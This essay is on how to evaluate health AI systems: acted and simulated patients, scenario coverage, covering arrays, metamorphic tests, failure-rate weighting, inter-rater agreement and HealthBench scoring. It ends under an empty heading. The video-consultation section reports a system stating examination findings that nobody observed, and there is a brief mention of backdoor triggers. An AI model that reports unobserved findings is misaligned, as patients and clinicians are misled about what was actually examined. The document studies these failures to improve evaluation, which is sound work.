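Reviewers of the study doubted that anyone would write to a chatbot with a prompt like the one it used, which had labelled fields for symptoms and history, required one of four letters as an answer, and told the system to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the four features. They also argued, less convincingly, that their error rates were probably a lower bound because real users would provide less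 complete information. Real users can also answer follow-up questions, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that changing only the answer format could turn some models' asthma advice from mostly wrong to always right.

### Acted patients and the OSCE

A live encounter tests whether the doctor, or the system, can get the information. Ronald Harden developed the OSCE in the 1970s. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, candidates now usually spend about 5 to 15 minutes at each station. An examiner scores them with a checklist, an overall rating or both. Station writers prepare instructions for the candidate, notes for the examiner, an equipment list, a script for the actor and a marking scheme, and they try the station out before the exam.

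*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical exam at five South Korean medical schools. Each of the 439 students went through eight 12-minute stations, seven with actors and one with a manikin, and examiners marked about 20 checklist items at each station. Although the actors all had more than five years' experience, they had two hours of training on their scenarios and more than two hours of rehearsal.

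All this is expensive. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* lists estimates of 86 to 181 euros per examinee. Park and colleagues calculated that adding two cases to their exam would require 32 more physician examiners and eight more actors.

### Why one case predicts another poorly

Exam organisers use many stations, despite the cost, because a candidate's performance depends heavily on the scenario, an effect called case specificity. A student who takes an excellent history from a patient with chest pain may do badly with a patient who has lost her memory, because the student has seen only the first problem on the wards. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined results from 39 studies. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.78 across the items within a station but only 0.66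 across stations. A common minimum for high-stakes exams is 0.8. Scores for communication skills were less reliable than scores for clinical skills across stations, but more reliable within a station.

A simple model shows why more stations help more than more examiners. Let *A* be the variance in candidates' overall ability, *S* the variance due to candidates doing better at some stations than others, and *E* the remaining error, including disagreement between examiners. With *s* stations and *r* examiners at each, the reliability of the total score is

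*A* / (*A* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*s* × *r*))

Suppose that *A*, *S* and *E* are 1, 3 and 2. With eight stations and one examiner at each, reliability is 0.62. Adding a second examiner at every station raises it to 0.67, while using the same 16 examiners to run 16 stations raises it to 0.76. Extra examiners at a station reduce only the contribution of *E*, so with eight stations reliability cannot exceed 0.73, however many examiners there are.

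Real exams fit this pattern fairly well. *Feasibility and reliability of the pandemic-adapted online-onsite hybrid graduation OSCE in Japan* projected that a reliability of 0.90 would take either 12 stations or eight raters. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* mentions an exam for surgical residents that took 38 stations, each about four and a half minutes long, to pass a reliability of 0.8. Stations that short may have tested little more than first impressions. Examiners still matter, and Brannick and colleagues recommend using many stations with two examiners at each.

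Park and colleagues disagree about the stations, concluding that adding checklist items would help more than adding cases because cases accounted for at most 2% of the variance in their exam. But that 2% measures how much harder some cases were for everyone. Case specificity is the interaction between student and case, which in their data was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the variance between students. Putting their estimates for the first exam day into the corresponding formula gives a reliability of 0.71. Doubling the items in each case would raise it to about 0.76, and doubling the cases would raise it to about 0.83. Their data therefore support adding cases where a school can afford them.

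The same reasoning applies to a test of one AI product, even though the test estimates how often the product fails and an OSCE ranks candidates. In both, only new scenarios reduce the uncertainty from sampling a few scenarios out of many. An AI system's performance can also vary extremely between scenarios. ChatGPT Health, for example, handled every stroke correctly and nearly every asthma attack wrongly. Adding a scenario is also much cheaper for an AI evaluator than for a medical school, so it will usually be more useful than adding a grader or rerunning an old case.

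### Video consultations with acted patients

Google had already tested an AI system with patient actors in its study of AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. Both AMIE and primary care physicians consulted with the actors by text chat, on 149 cases according to Mansouri and colleagues. AI systems have matched or outscored doctors in such comparisons, but text chat leaves out everything a doctor would see or hear. A patient who is badly short of breath may never mention it in a chat, though anyone on a video call would notice.

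Shah and colleagues, most of them also at Google, moved the format to live video in a study they released in May 2026. They compared four arms:

- AI co-clinician, their own system, in which one model talks to the patient while another plans the consultation
- the same system without the planner
- OpenAI's GPT-Realtime
- a pool of three primary care physicians

Physicians at two US academic centres wrote 20 scenarios, and ten resident doctors played the patients, since an actor needs medical knowledge to portray, say, a torn shoulder tendon under examination. Each resident played their assigned cases to all four arms in random order. In this crossover design, differences between actors and between cases affect every arm equally. A second resident repeated ten of the cases, making 30 consultations per arm and 120 in all.

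The residents scored each consultation with a general rubric and with a checklist written for the case. These are some of the checklist scores, as percentages of the available points:

| Skill | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 91.7 | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| Detecting warning signs | 86.7 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| Physical examination | 73.2 | 51.5 | 17.8 |

AI co-clinician scored closer to the physicians on the general rubric, with 73% to their 84% for the list of possible diagnoses and 82% to their 90% for the management plan. The case-specific checklists revealed omissions that the general ratings did not, such as the system's failure to properly screen for self-harm in the depression case. Across 140 comparisons, one for each skill in each case, the physicians did better in 72, the system did better in 19, and they tied in 49.

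Some failures could only have appeared on video. The system told one patient to "follow my finger", although it had no finger. More seriously, it sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted its working diagnosis. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion". A written vignette could not have revealed this error, because it would have included the findings.

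The equal triage scores are encouraging but imprecise, since with 30 consultations the system's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The paper also calls the system's communication statistically non-inferior to the physicians', at 75% against 92%, but doesn't state a non-inferiority margin. A 17-point gap would probably exceed most margins a hospital might choose.

Another weakness in the scoring was that the residents graded the consultations themselves and knew when they were talking to a physician, though they didn't know which AI system they were talking to. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) handled this better, at least for comparing two versions of a model. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients, and 15 others graded transcripts with identifying details removed. Neither group knew which version had conducted the interview.

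Professional knowledge makes doctors convincing as patients in some ways but not others. The residents followed examination instructions precisely and probably used the right words for their symptoms, which many patients would not do. They also had nothing at stake. Shah and colleagues report that real patients in a later trial of AMIE rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had.

### Simulated users

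Using a model to play the patient avoids the cost of actors and the effects of fatigue on their performance. But the evaluator has to check that the model sticks to the facts of the case, talks like a patient and reacts like one. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

How well a simulator sticks to the facts depends a good deal on how the evaluator prepares it. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* compared two ways of simulating the same 30 psychiatric cases. When the model was given the raw case and told to play the patient, experts flagged at least one error in 16 of 30 interviews. That fell to 4 of 30 when the model was given a structured profile built from the case. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 24 of the raw-case interviews and 29 of the structured-profile interviews. An evaluator using the raw cases could easily have blamed the tested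 system for mistakes caused by the simulator.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models talk like patients by comparing ten models with human actors who had played patients in 21 recorded consultations about breathing problems. The models received the same case details and the same questions from the doctor. Most conveyed broadly similar information to the actors, but all ten used fewer fillers and hesitations, had a more varied vocabulary, and kept closer to the doctor's question. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to this, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words and Mixtral-8x7B nearly 90.

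These differences make the tested system's job easier, because a patient who answers every question fully and directly needs less follow-up. The comparison may also understate the problem. The simulated patients were compared with people acting as patients, and the doctor's lines were fixed in advance, so a simulated patient who wandered off the subject could not have diverted the doctor.

Simulated users' reactions are the hardest part to get right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined moments in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, when the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compared the user's real next message with what a simulator wrote in the same place. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed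 back 27.1% of the time in both situations.

The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. Luna disputed 21% of the assistant's challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those it judged incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. Luna sometimes contradicted the belief it was supposed to hold because the belief was false. Showing it examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it respond to being challenged. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to challenges much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often, up to 50% of the time. Models labeled the messages, and a different judge put Luna's gap near zero, so the exact figures are uncertain.

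In many health scenarios, a simulated user may accept advice that a real user would resist. For example, a real user who has decided that his chest pain is indigestion may argue when the assistant tells him to call an ambulance, because he dislikes the advice. A simulator that recognises a heart attack may simply agree, so the evaluator never learns whether the assistant would stand by its advice if challenged. Clinicians in the study by Saggar and colleagues similarly noticed that ChatGPT's simulated patients changed their minds too easily.

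### Adding communication noise

Evaluators can make simulated patients more difficult. Mansouri and colleagues defined six kinds of communication noise: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to disclose embarrassing facts, and fixed ideas picked up online. Each simulated patient had two of these, at mild to fairly severe levels. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a 45-year-old woman's heart attack after six turns when she described her symptoms clearly. When she was vague about the timing and used simpler words, the conversation lasted 14 turns and ended in the wrong diagnosis.

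Telling the model that plays the patient to act confused also encourages it to invent things. If the patient makes up a pain in her leg, the case changes, and the expected diagnosis may no longer be right. Mansouri and colleagues therefore had a second process compare each medical statement with the patient's record, using a large medical vocabulary so that "sugar" could count as diabetes. If the model had invented something, it had to try again. Without any check, the fabrication rate was 24.2%. A check using prompting alone reduced it to 17.8%, and the full system reduced it to 6.7%, while ratings of realism fell only slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

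Across 300 cases, noise reduced the accuracy of all seven models that played the doctor. The best, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the worst, Mistral-7B, from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34–55% longer. Models with extra medical training lost about as much accuracy as general models of similar size. All seven are older open-weight models, so current systems may be less affected.

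The drop partly reflects cases that a human doctor would also have missed, because some patients withheld facts that the diagnosis depended on. Mansouri and colleagues had no human doctors interview the same patients, so nobody knows how many such cases there were. They attributed 44% of the failures to irrelevant remarks that misled the model, 38% to everyday expressions that it failed to clarify, and 18% to diagnosing too early. A good doctor can avoid all three by asking another question. To separate these errors from cases that no one could have solved, an evaluator should record which facts the simulated patient disclosed and which it would have disclosed if asked.

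## Covering the range of situations

A set of well-written scenarios can still miss the situations in which a system fails, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A health assistant, for example, accepts any text. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, and if just one in 10³⁰ made sense, there would still be 10³⁰ sensible messages.

Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, point out that a program with 270 two-way branches in sequence may have more possible paths than the universe has atoms. But testers can often group inputs that the program should treat alike. If a door opens to employees from 9 am to 5 pm, testers who try it at 4:00 am also learn a good deal about how it behaves at 7:03 am. Evaluators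 have weaker grounds for grouping a language model's inputs, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could reverse one model's asthma advice by changing only the answer format.

### Choosing a denominator

Nobody can list every input, so a coverage figure is always a share of a shorter list that people drew up. "90% coverage" means little unless the evaluator says what is on that list.

| What the evaluator covers | Denominator | What full coverage can still miss |
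|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Harms on an agreed list, such as a missed stroke | A harm nobody listed |
| User groups | Groups named in the intended use | Differences within a group |
| Task types | Kinds of request the product is offered for | Requests that users make anyway |
| Combinations of factors | Every pair, or every triple, of factor levels | Larger combinations, and factors nobody listed |
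| Ranges of values | Cells of a grid laid over the ranges | Failures between the tested points |

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covered 21 clinical domains, but among the cases with one correct answer, 11 of the 13 domains in the published breakdown had just one clinical story each. The system got only 1 of 32 gastrointestinal responses right. All 32 were about one young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, so the system might do much better on heartburn. According to the supplement, domains should not be compared on so few vignettes.

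### How vehicle engineers divide up traffic

Vehicle engineers draw up such a list more systematically. They start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate, such as motorways in daylight without snow. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), draft guidance for the UN rules on automated driving, includes detailed advice on defining this domain. The domain limits what the tests must cover, much as the intended use does for a health assistant. Snow can still start halfway through a journey, so the tests also need scenarios in which the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain.

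Engineers testing automated driving commonly describe a situation in layers: the road's layout and surface, signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users and their movements, and weather and light. They can then move the same manoeuvre from a dry straight road to a wet bend without rewriting it.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity an exact value. The cut-in below follows a storyboard from *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018), with illustrative numbers.

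| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the automated vehicle and moves into the right lane in front of it |
| Logical | Automated vehicle at 80–130 km/h; other car between 30 km/h slower and 20 km/h faster when it moves across; gap 5–60 m; lane change lasting 2–6 seconds; road dry or wet |
| Concrete | Automated vehicle at 110 km/h; other car at 90 km/h; gap 20 m; lane change lasting 3 seconds; road wet |

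Each level suits a different stage of the work. Safety engineers can discuss the functional version before anyone has built the vehicle, but a simulator can't run it. Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019), in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, worked out how to turn the keywords of such a description into the parameters a simulator needs. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard, adds an "abstract" level between functional and logical. At this level, software can read a description such as "an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle" and generate more specific scenarios from it.

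One logical scenario contains cases of very different difficulty. In the concrete example, the vehicles would collide after 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. With a 5-metre gap and a car 30 km/h slower, they would collide after 0.6 seconds. The simpler driver model in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the risk and start braking, so the modelled driver would crash too. An evaluator therefore has to decide which collisions count as failures before reporting how many there were.

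Passing one concrete test is only weak evidence that the vehicle would pass across the rest of the range. Testing ten values of each of the four numerical quantities on both road surfaces takes 20,000 runs, which is feasible in simulation but impractical on a test track. Even then, the vehicle could fail at a value between two of those tested.

The same three levels show a gap in the ChatGPT Health study. Its asthma vignette was a concrete scenario: a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times, with partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen saturation was 93–94%. A logical scenario based on it would vary the oxygen level, the hours of wheezing and the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, which the system had treated as reassuring. Testing values across these ranges would show at what point, if any, the system starts sending the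 patient to hospital.

### Covering combinations of factors

Some failures occur only when two or more conditions coincide. Suppose an evaluator of a health assistant picks ten factors, each with three levels, including the user's age, how long the symptoms have lasted and how clearly the user writes. There are 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations of all ten factors, but only 405 combinations of two factors, because the ten factors form 45 pairs and each pair has nine combinations of levels.

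With ten three-level factors, a single test covers 45 of the 405 possible pairs of values, one for each pair of factors, so a small number of tests can cover them all. A set of tests that does this is called a covering array. The smallest possible array for these factors has 14 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). The minimum grows slowly as factors are added, since five three-level factors already need 11 tests.

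The number of tests rises much faster when the evaluator covers larger combinations. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests that covers every four-way combination of ten six-level factors, which have about 60 million complete combinations. NIST presents its array sizes as upper bounds, and Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some NIST arrays are substantially larger than the smallest known.

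*Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes the method behind NIST's tables. To cover pairs of three-level factors, the program begins with nine tests, one for each combination of the first two factors. It then adds the third factor to those tests, choosing the levels that cover the most new pairs, and writes extra tests for any pairs still missing. It repeats these steps for each remaining factor. The program can produce an array quickly, but the array may not be the smallest possible.

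A smaller example is easier to check by eye. The ChatGPT Health study varied four two-level factors and ran all 16 combinations. A five-test array published by NIST, filled in here with the study's factors, covers every pair:

| Test | Race | Gender | Minimising remark | Obstacle to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Man | No | No |
| 2 | White | Woman | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Black | Man | Yes | Yes |
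| 4 | Black | Woman | No | Yes |
| 5 | Black | Woman | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but the tests cover only five of the eight possible combinations of three columns. For instance, no row has a Black man without a minimising remark.

Evaluators can report this shortfall using either of two measures that Kuhn and colleagues distinguish: the share of individual combinations that a test set covers, or the share of factor groups for which it covers every combination. For triples, the five tests score 20 of 32 (62.5%) on the first measure and 0 of 4 on the second. A report that gives only "three-way coverage" could mean either. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, so an evaluator can also measure a set that wasn't built from a covering array.

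Using all 16 variants of each vignette limited how many vignettes the study could include, and its original set had only two clear emergencies. Eight variants are enough to cover every combination of any three of the four factors, with each level appearing equally often. The same 960 responses would then have covered 120 vignettes rather than 60. The researchers could no longer have told whether the remark mattered more for women or the obstacle mattered more for Black patients, and they would have had to write and check twice as many cases. But most of the variations hardly changed the advice, so readers would have learned more about the system's safety from additional emergencies.

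The levels chosen for each factor matter as much as the array. For numerical factors, Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing values at each boundary and just to either side of it. If a cash machine may pay out up to $300, testers should try exactly $300, because a programmer may have written "less than 300" by mistake. Some combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. The evaluator should exclude these combinations when generating the array, because deleting the tests that contain them afterwards can remove other pairs that no remaining test covers.

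### What pairwise tests miss

Suppose the assistant fails only when a user is over 75, takes blood thinners and mentions a fall in passing. An array built to cover pairs may never put all three conditions in the same message. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, show that *k* factors with *v* levels each have C(*k*, *t*) × *vᵗ* combinations of size *t*, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. For ten three-level factors, there are 3,240 triples. Each test covers 120 of them, so 14 tests cover at most 1,680, or 52%. The same 14 tests cover 100% of pairs and 0.02% of complete combinations.

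How much this matters depends on how many factors typically combine to cause a failure. In one NASA database application that NIST studied, a single value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. Across the systems NIST examined, no failure involved more than six factors. Kuhn and colleagues still warn that pairwise testing "may miss 10% to 40% or more of system bugs", which they consider too many for critical software.

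Those figures come from conventional programs, where a fault often sits in a branch of code that runs only under certain conditions. A language model has no such branches for particular symptoms, and its reply can depend on everything in the message at once. NIST's data give no reason to think that six factors would be enough for a chatbot. A model's output also varies from run to run, so testing a combination once may miss a failure that would appear in another run. For language models, a covering array is best used as an efficient way to spread tests over the factors that testers have thought of.

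### Checking answers against each other

Larger test sets need more expected answers, and experts have to agree on each one. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem. A metamorphic test avoids part of this problem by comparing the system's answers to two related inputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The evaluator changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's race in an asthma case, and checks that the advice stays the same.

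Some changes to a scenario should move the answer in only one direction. For example, adding evidence of an emergency should never make the advice less urgent. ChatGPT Health failed a check of this kind on diabetic ketoacidosis. When the vignette gave only symptoms and history, the system sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses. When the vignette also included laboratory results that met the diagnostic criteria, the system recommended waiting 24–48 hours in 5 of 16 responses.

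The natural denominator is the number of matched pairs, because overall rates can hide differences within them. Across 14 vignettes that called for care within 48 hours or sooner, the system under-triaged white patients in 16 of 112 responses and Black patients in 19 of 112. Changing the patient's race might have altered the outcome in only 3 pairs, all in the same direction, or in as many as 35, with most of the changes cancelling out. A metamorphic analysis would count the pairs whose outcomes changed and rerun identical prompts to measure how often the advice changes without any edit.

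The evaluator has to justify on medical grounds each expectation that the advice will match. Changing a patient from a man to a woman, for example, can properly change the advice about abdominal pain, because she might be pregnant. A system can also pass by being consistently wrong, as it would on the race test if it told every asthma patient in the study to wait.

### Searching for failures

Covering arrays and grids fix the tests in advance, whereas an adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. With the cut-in, a program might shorten the gap whenever the vehicle brakes late, and continue until the vehicle crashes. With a chatbot, another model might rewrite a patient's message many times and keep the versions that draw the least urgent advice. The search can reach failures that a fixed set of the same size would probably miss. It works best when results get gradually worse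 as the search approaches a failure. With a hidden trigger, such as a secret phrase that a model has been trained to react to, the results may stay normal until the search finds the trigger itself.

The search concentrates its tests where failures occur, so the share of tests that fail does not estimate the vehicle's overall failure rate. Suppose the vehicle crashes in only one corner of the cut-in's range, which makes up 0.5% of the grid. A random sample of 1,000 grid points would produce about five crashes. A search that found the corner and stayed near it might produce 600 crashes in 1,000 runs with the same vehicle. The 0.5% would not be the crash rate on the road either, because real drivers do not choose their gaps and speeds evenly from a grid.

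An evaluator can estimate the failure rate in real use by drawing tests at random with known probabilities. Let *p* be how often a situation occurs in real use and *q* the probability of drawing it for the test. Each failure counts as *p*/*q* instead of 1, and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. Suppose real cut-ins fall in the dangerous corner once in 10,000, and the evaluator draws half of 1,000 tests from it. Each crash there counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If all 500 of those tests end in a crash and no others do, the weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The method requires a good estimate of *p* and a chance of drawing every situation that can fail. For most adaptive searches, the evaluator cannot determine *q*, because each choice depends on what the search has already found.

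Search results are still useful for adding hazards to the list and for checking repairs. In Hungar's procedure, engineers test concrete cut-ins, identify the critical ones, examine these in more detail and combine them in a risk chart.

### Weighting the ChatGPT Health results

The emergency results from ChatGPT Health raise the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues called asthma and ketoacidosis "evolving" emergencies because the danger depends on how the illness is progressing. They called the other four emergencies "classic". ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 evolving cases and 0 of 128 classic cases, or 17% overall.

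That 17% depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers happened to write. If they had added four more classic emergencies and the system had handled them all correctly, the pooled rate would have fallen to 10% with no change in the product. The 52% for evolving emergencies is just as arbitrary, because it gives equal weight to asthma, where the system failed in 87.5% of responses, and ketoacidosis, where it failed in 15.6%.

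To estimate a population rate, the evaluator multiplies each condition's failure rate by its share of real emergencies and adds the results. The first row below uses the study's own mix, and the other two are invented.

| Mix of the six emergencies | Asthma | Ketoacidosis | Four classic | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 17.2% |
| Mostly classic | 4% | 1% | 95% | 3.7% |
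| Half evolving | 40% | 10% | 50% | 36.6% |

The right share for each type of emergency is its share among people who consult the assistant, which may differ from its share in emergency departments. Someone with a sudden, tearing chest pain will probably call an ambulance, while someone whose wheezing has slowly worsened since morning is more likely to ask a chatbot first. Evolving emergencies may well be more common among the assistant's users than among patients arriving at hospital.

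Weighting cannot make up for untested conditions. Suppose asthma accounts for 10% of the assistant's emergencies, ketoacidosis for 3% and the four classic conditions for 27%. The measured failures contribute about 9 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 60% of emergencies, including heart attacks and sepsis, could add between 0 and 60 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 69%. Each condition was also tested with only one clinical story, and milder or more severe versions might produce different results.

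The label "evolving" may not explain the failures either, since 28 of the 33 involved asthma. A better test would follow the same disease through its stages. The ketoacidosis vignette described a fairly early case, with a blood pH of 7.31. Rerunning it at progressively lower pH values, and varying the severity of other conditions in the same way, would show whether the system generally misses emergencies until they are obvious or has a particular problem with asthma.

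An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That is a fair objection to treating 52% or 17% as the failure rate among users, but it doesn't excuse the advice to the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no usage data to calculate a better figure. OpenAI could help by publishing how often users ask about each kind of emergency. Without that data, the results are more informative broken down by condition than combined into a single percentage.

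## Scoring the answers

Every percentage in the ChatGPT Health study is based on answers that somebody marked right or wrong. Those marks depend on what the experts expected, the format the system had to answer in, and who read the reply. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the study's clear-emergency vignettes on six other models, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the message and the answer format they requested.

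### Making a reference standard

A reference standard is the answer or judgement against which evaluators score an output. Laboratory tests can provide it for some medical questions, such as whether a blood sample contains bacteria. Evaluators rely on expert judgement for questions that tests can't settle, such as whether a wheezing patient should go to hospital tonight or see a doctor tomorrow.

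If the experts who independently label a case disagree, the label is adjudicated, meaning that another expert decides or the group discusses the case until it agrees. Evaluators should keep the original labels, because the adjudicated labels make every case look equally certain. If two physicians chose "emergency department now" and a third chose "within 24–48 hours", a system that gives the third physician's answer makes a more defensible error than one that tells the patient to stay at home.

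For borderline cases, evaluators can accept a range of answers, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for half of their vignettes. This avoids penalising a system for a choice that good doctors disagree about, but it makes the test easier. On a four-level scale, random guessing passes 25% of cases with one accepted answer and 50% of cases with two.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentage agreement can look high just because most cases are alike. Suppose two physicians decide whether each of 100 cases is an emergency:

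| | B: emergency | B: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not an emergency | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 cases. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 65%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

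κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Fleiss' kappa, which Ramaswamy and colleagues used, extends the idea to three or more raters. For ordered levels such as triage, a weighted kappa treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

Evaluators should publish the table along with kappa. Here, at least one physician saw an emergency in 30 cases, but the physicians agreed on only 15 of those, which matters a great deal if the test is about emergencies. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the physicians had agreed on 40 emergencies and 45 non-emergencies, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.70.

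When experts score a system's answers, they can disagree about what the system said or about what good care is. Suppose a reply tells a patient to get seen today and to go to the emergency department if the symptoms worsen. One physician may read this as emergency advice and another as advice to see a doctor soon. Clearer scoring instructions can resolve that disagreement. If both read it as advice to see a doctor soon but only one thinks that is soon enough, the evaluator needs more clinical opinions or a wider range of accepted answers. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, the evaluator should ask each expert separately what the answer advises and what it should have advised.

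### Choices, checklists, rubrics and ratings

| Method | How it produces a score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice | The system picks one option | Conditional advice has to fit a single option |
| Checklist | A grader ticks off required items | A harmful statement may not be on the list |
| Weighted rubric | A grader adds and subtracts points for each criterion | Minor merits can offset a dangerous omission |
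| Global rating | An expert gives an overall mark | Experts differ in strictness, and fluent writing can hide gaps |

Fixed choices are the easiest to score, but software can still misread them. In one experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked models to end with one of four recommendations. At first, their program could not handle answers with formatting marks, so it recorded over-triage that had not happened.

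With several criteria per case, the evaluator has to decide whether strengths can make up for failures. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, requires every criterion to be met and contrasts this with OpenAI's HealthBench, where points for one criterion can offset failure on another. PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic health records, has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases and counts a case as a success only if every checkpoint passes. Under this rule, an agent that independently passed each checkpoint 90% of the time would complete only 48% of cases with seven checkpoints. For emergency advice, at least one criterion should be mandatory, because a sympathetic tone does not make up for failing to send someone to hospital.

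### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. A response's score is its total points, including any deductions, divided by the total positive points available.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, works through a conversation with a woman who has type 2 diabetes and is afraid of starting insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A response that meets only the four positive criteria scores 22/22. Very different errors can lead to similar scores. A response that meets all four positive criteria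 but invents a test result scores 14/22, or 64%, while one whose only fault is omitting safety monitoring scores 15/22, or 68%.

The overall average is even less informative. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations concern emergency referrals, so a model could score zero on all of them and lose less than 10 points overall.

HealthBench is also losing its ability to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes it as approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), an open project that selects medical benchmarks, independently ran eight models on both. It kept HealthBench Professional but dropped HealthBench because its scores barely separated the models.

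HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks in which clinicians ask for help, selected from 15,079 conversations. According to Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, about a third came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't estimate average performance in a clinic. OpenAI reported these results in September 2026:

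| Model | Adjusted score | Unadjusted score | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Astra's answers exceed 2,000 characters by 1,185 on average, which lowers its score by about 3.5 points.

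When OpenAI launched the benchmark, physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product thus added 10.9 points to the model's score, more than twice the 4.4-point gap between the model alone and the physicians.

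These figures are weak evidence that models advise better than doctors. Unaided physicians scored 13% on the original HealthBench, but 39% of its criteria measure completeness, so a short, correct answer will miss many of them. Expert ratings avoid this problem. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers and a separate panel compared them with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians across its criteria and found that it missed warning signs less often. This is better evidence, although OpenAI was again testing its own product. Such comparisons also need blinding, which is difficult because an answer's length and style may reveal that a model wrote it.

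Rubric scores can also be wrong because of configuration or scripting errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. *MDIA* (2026) points out that 115 of the 525 Professional conversations include a second message from the user, but a reference scoring script passes only the last user message to the model. A model tested with that script can lose points for not using information it never received.

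### Checking a model grader

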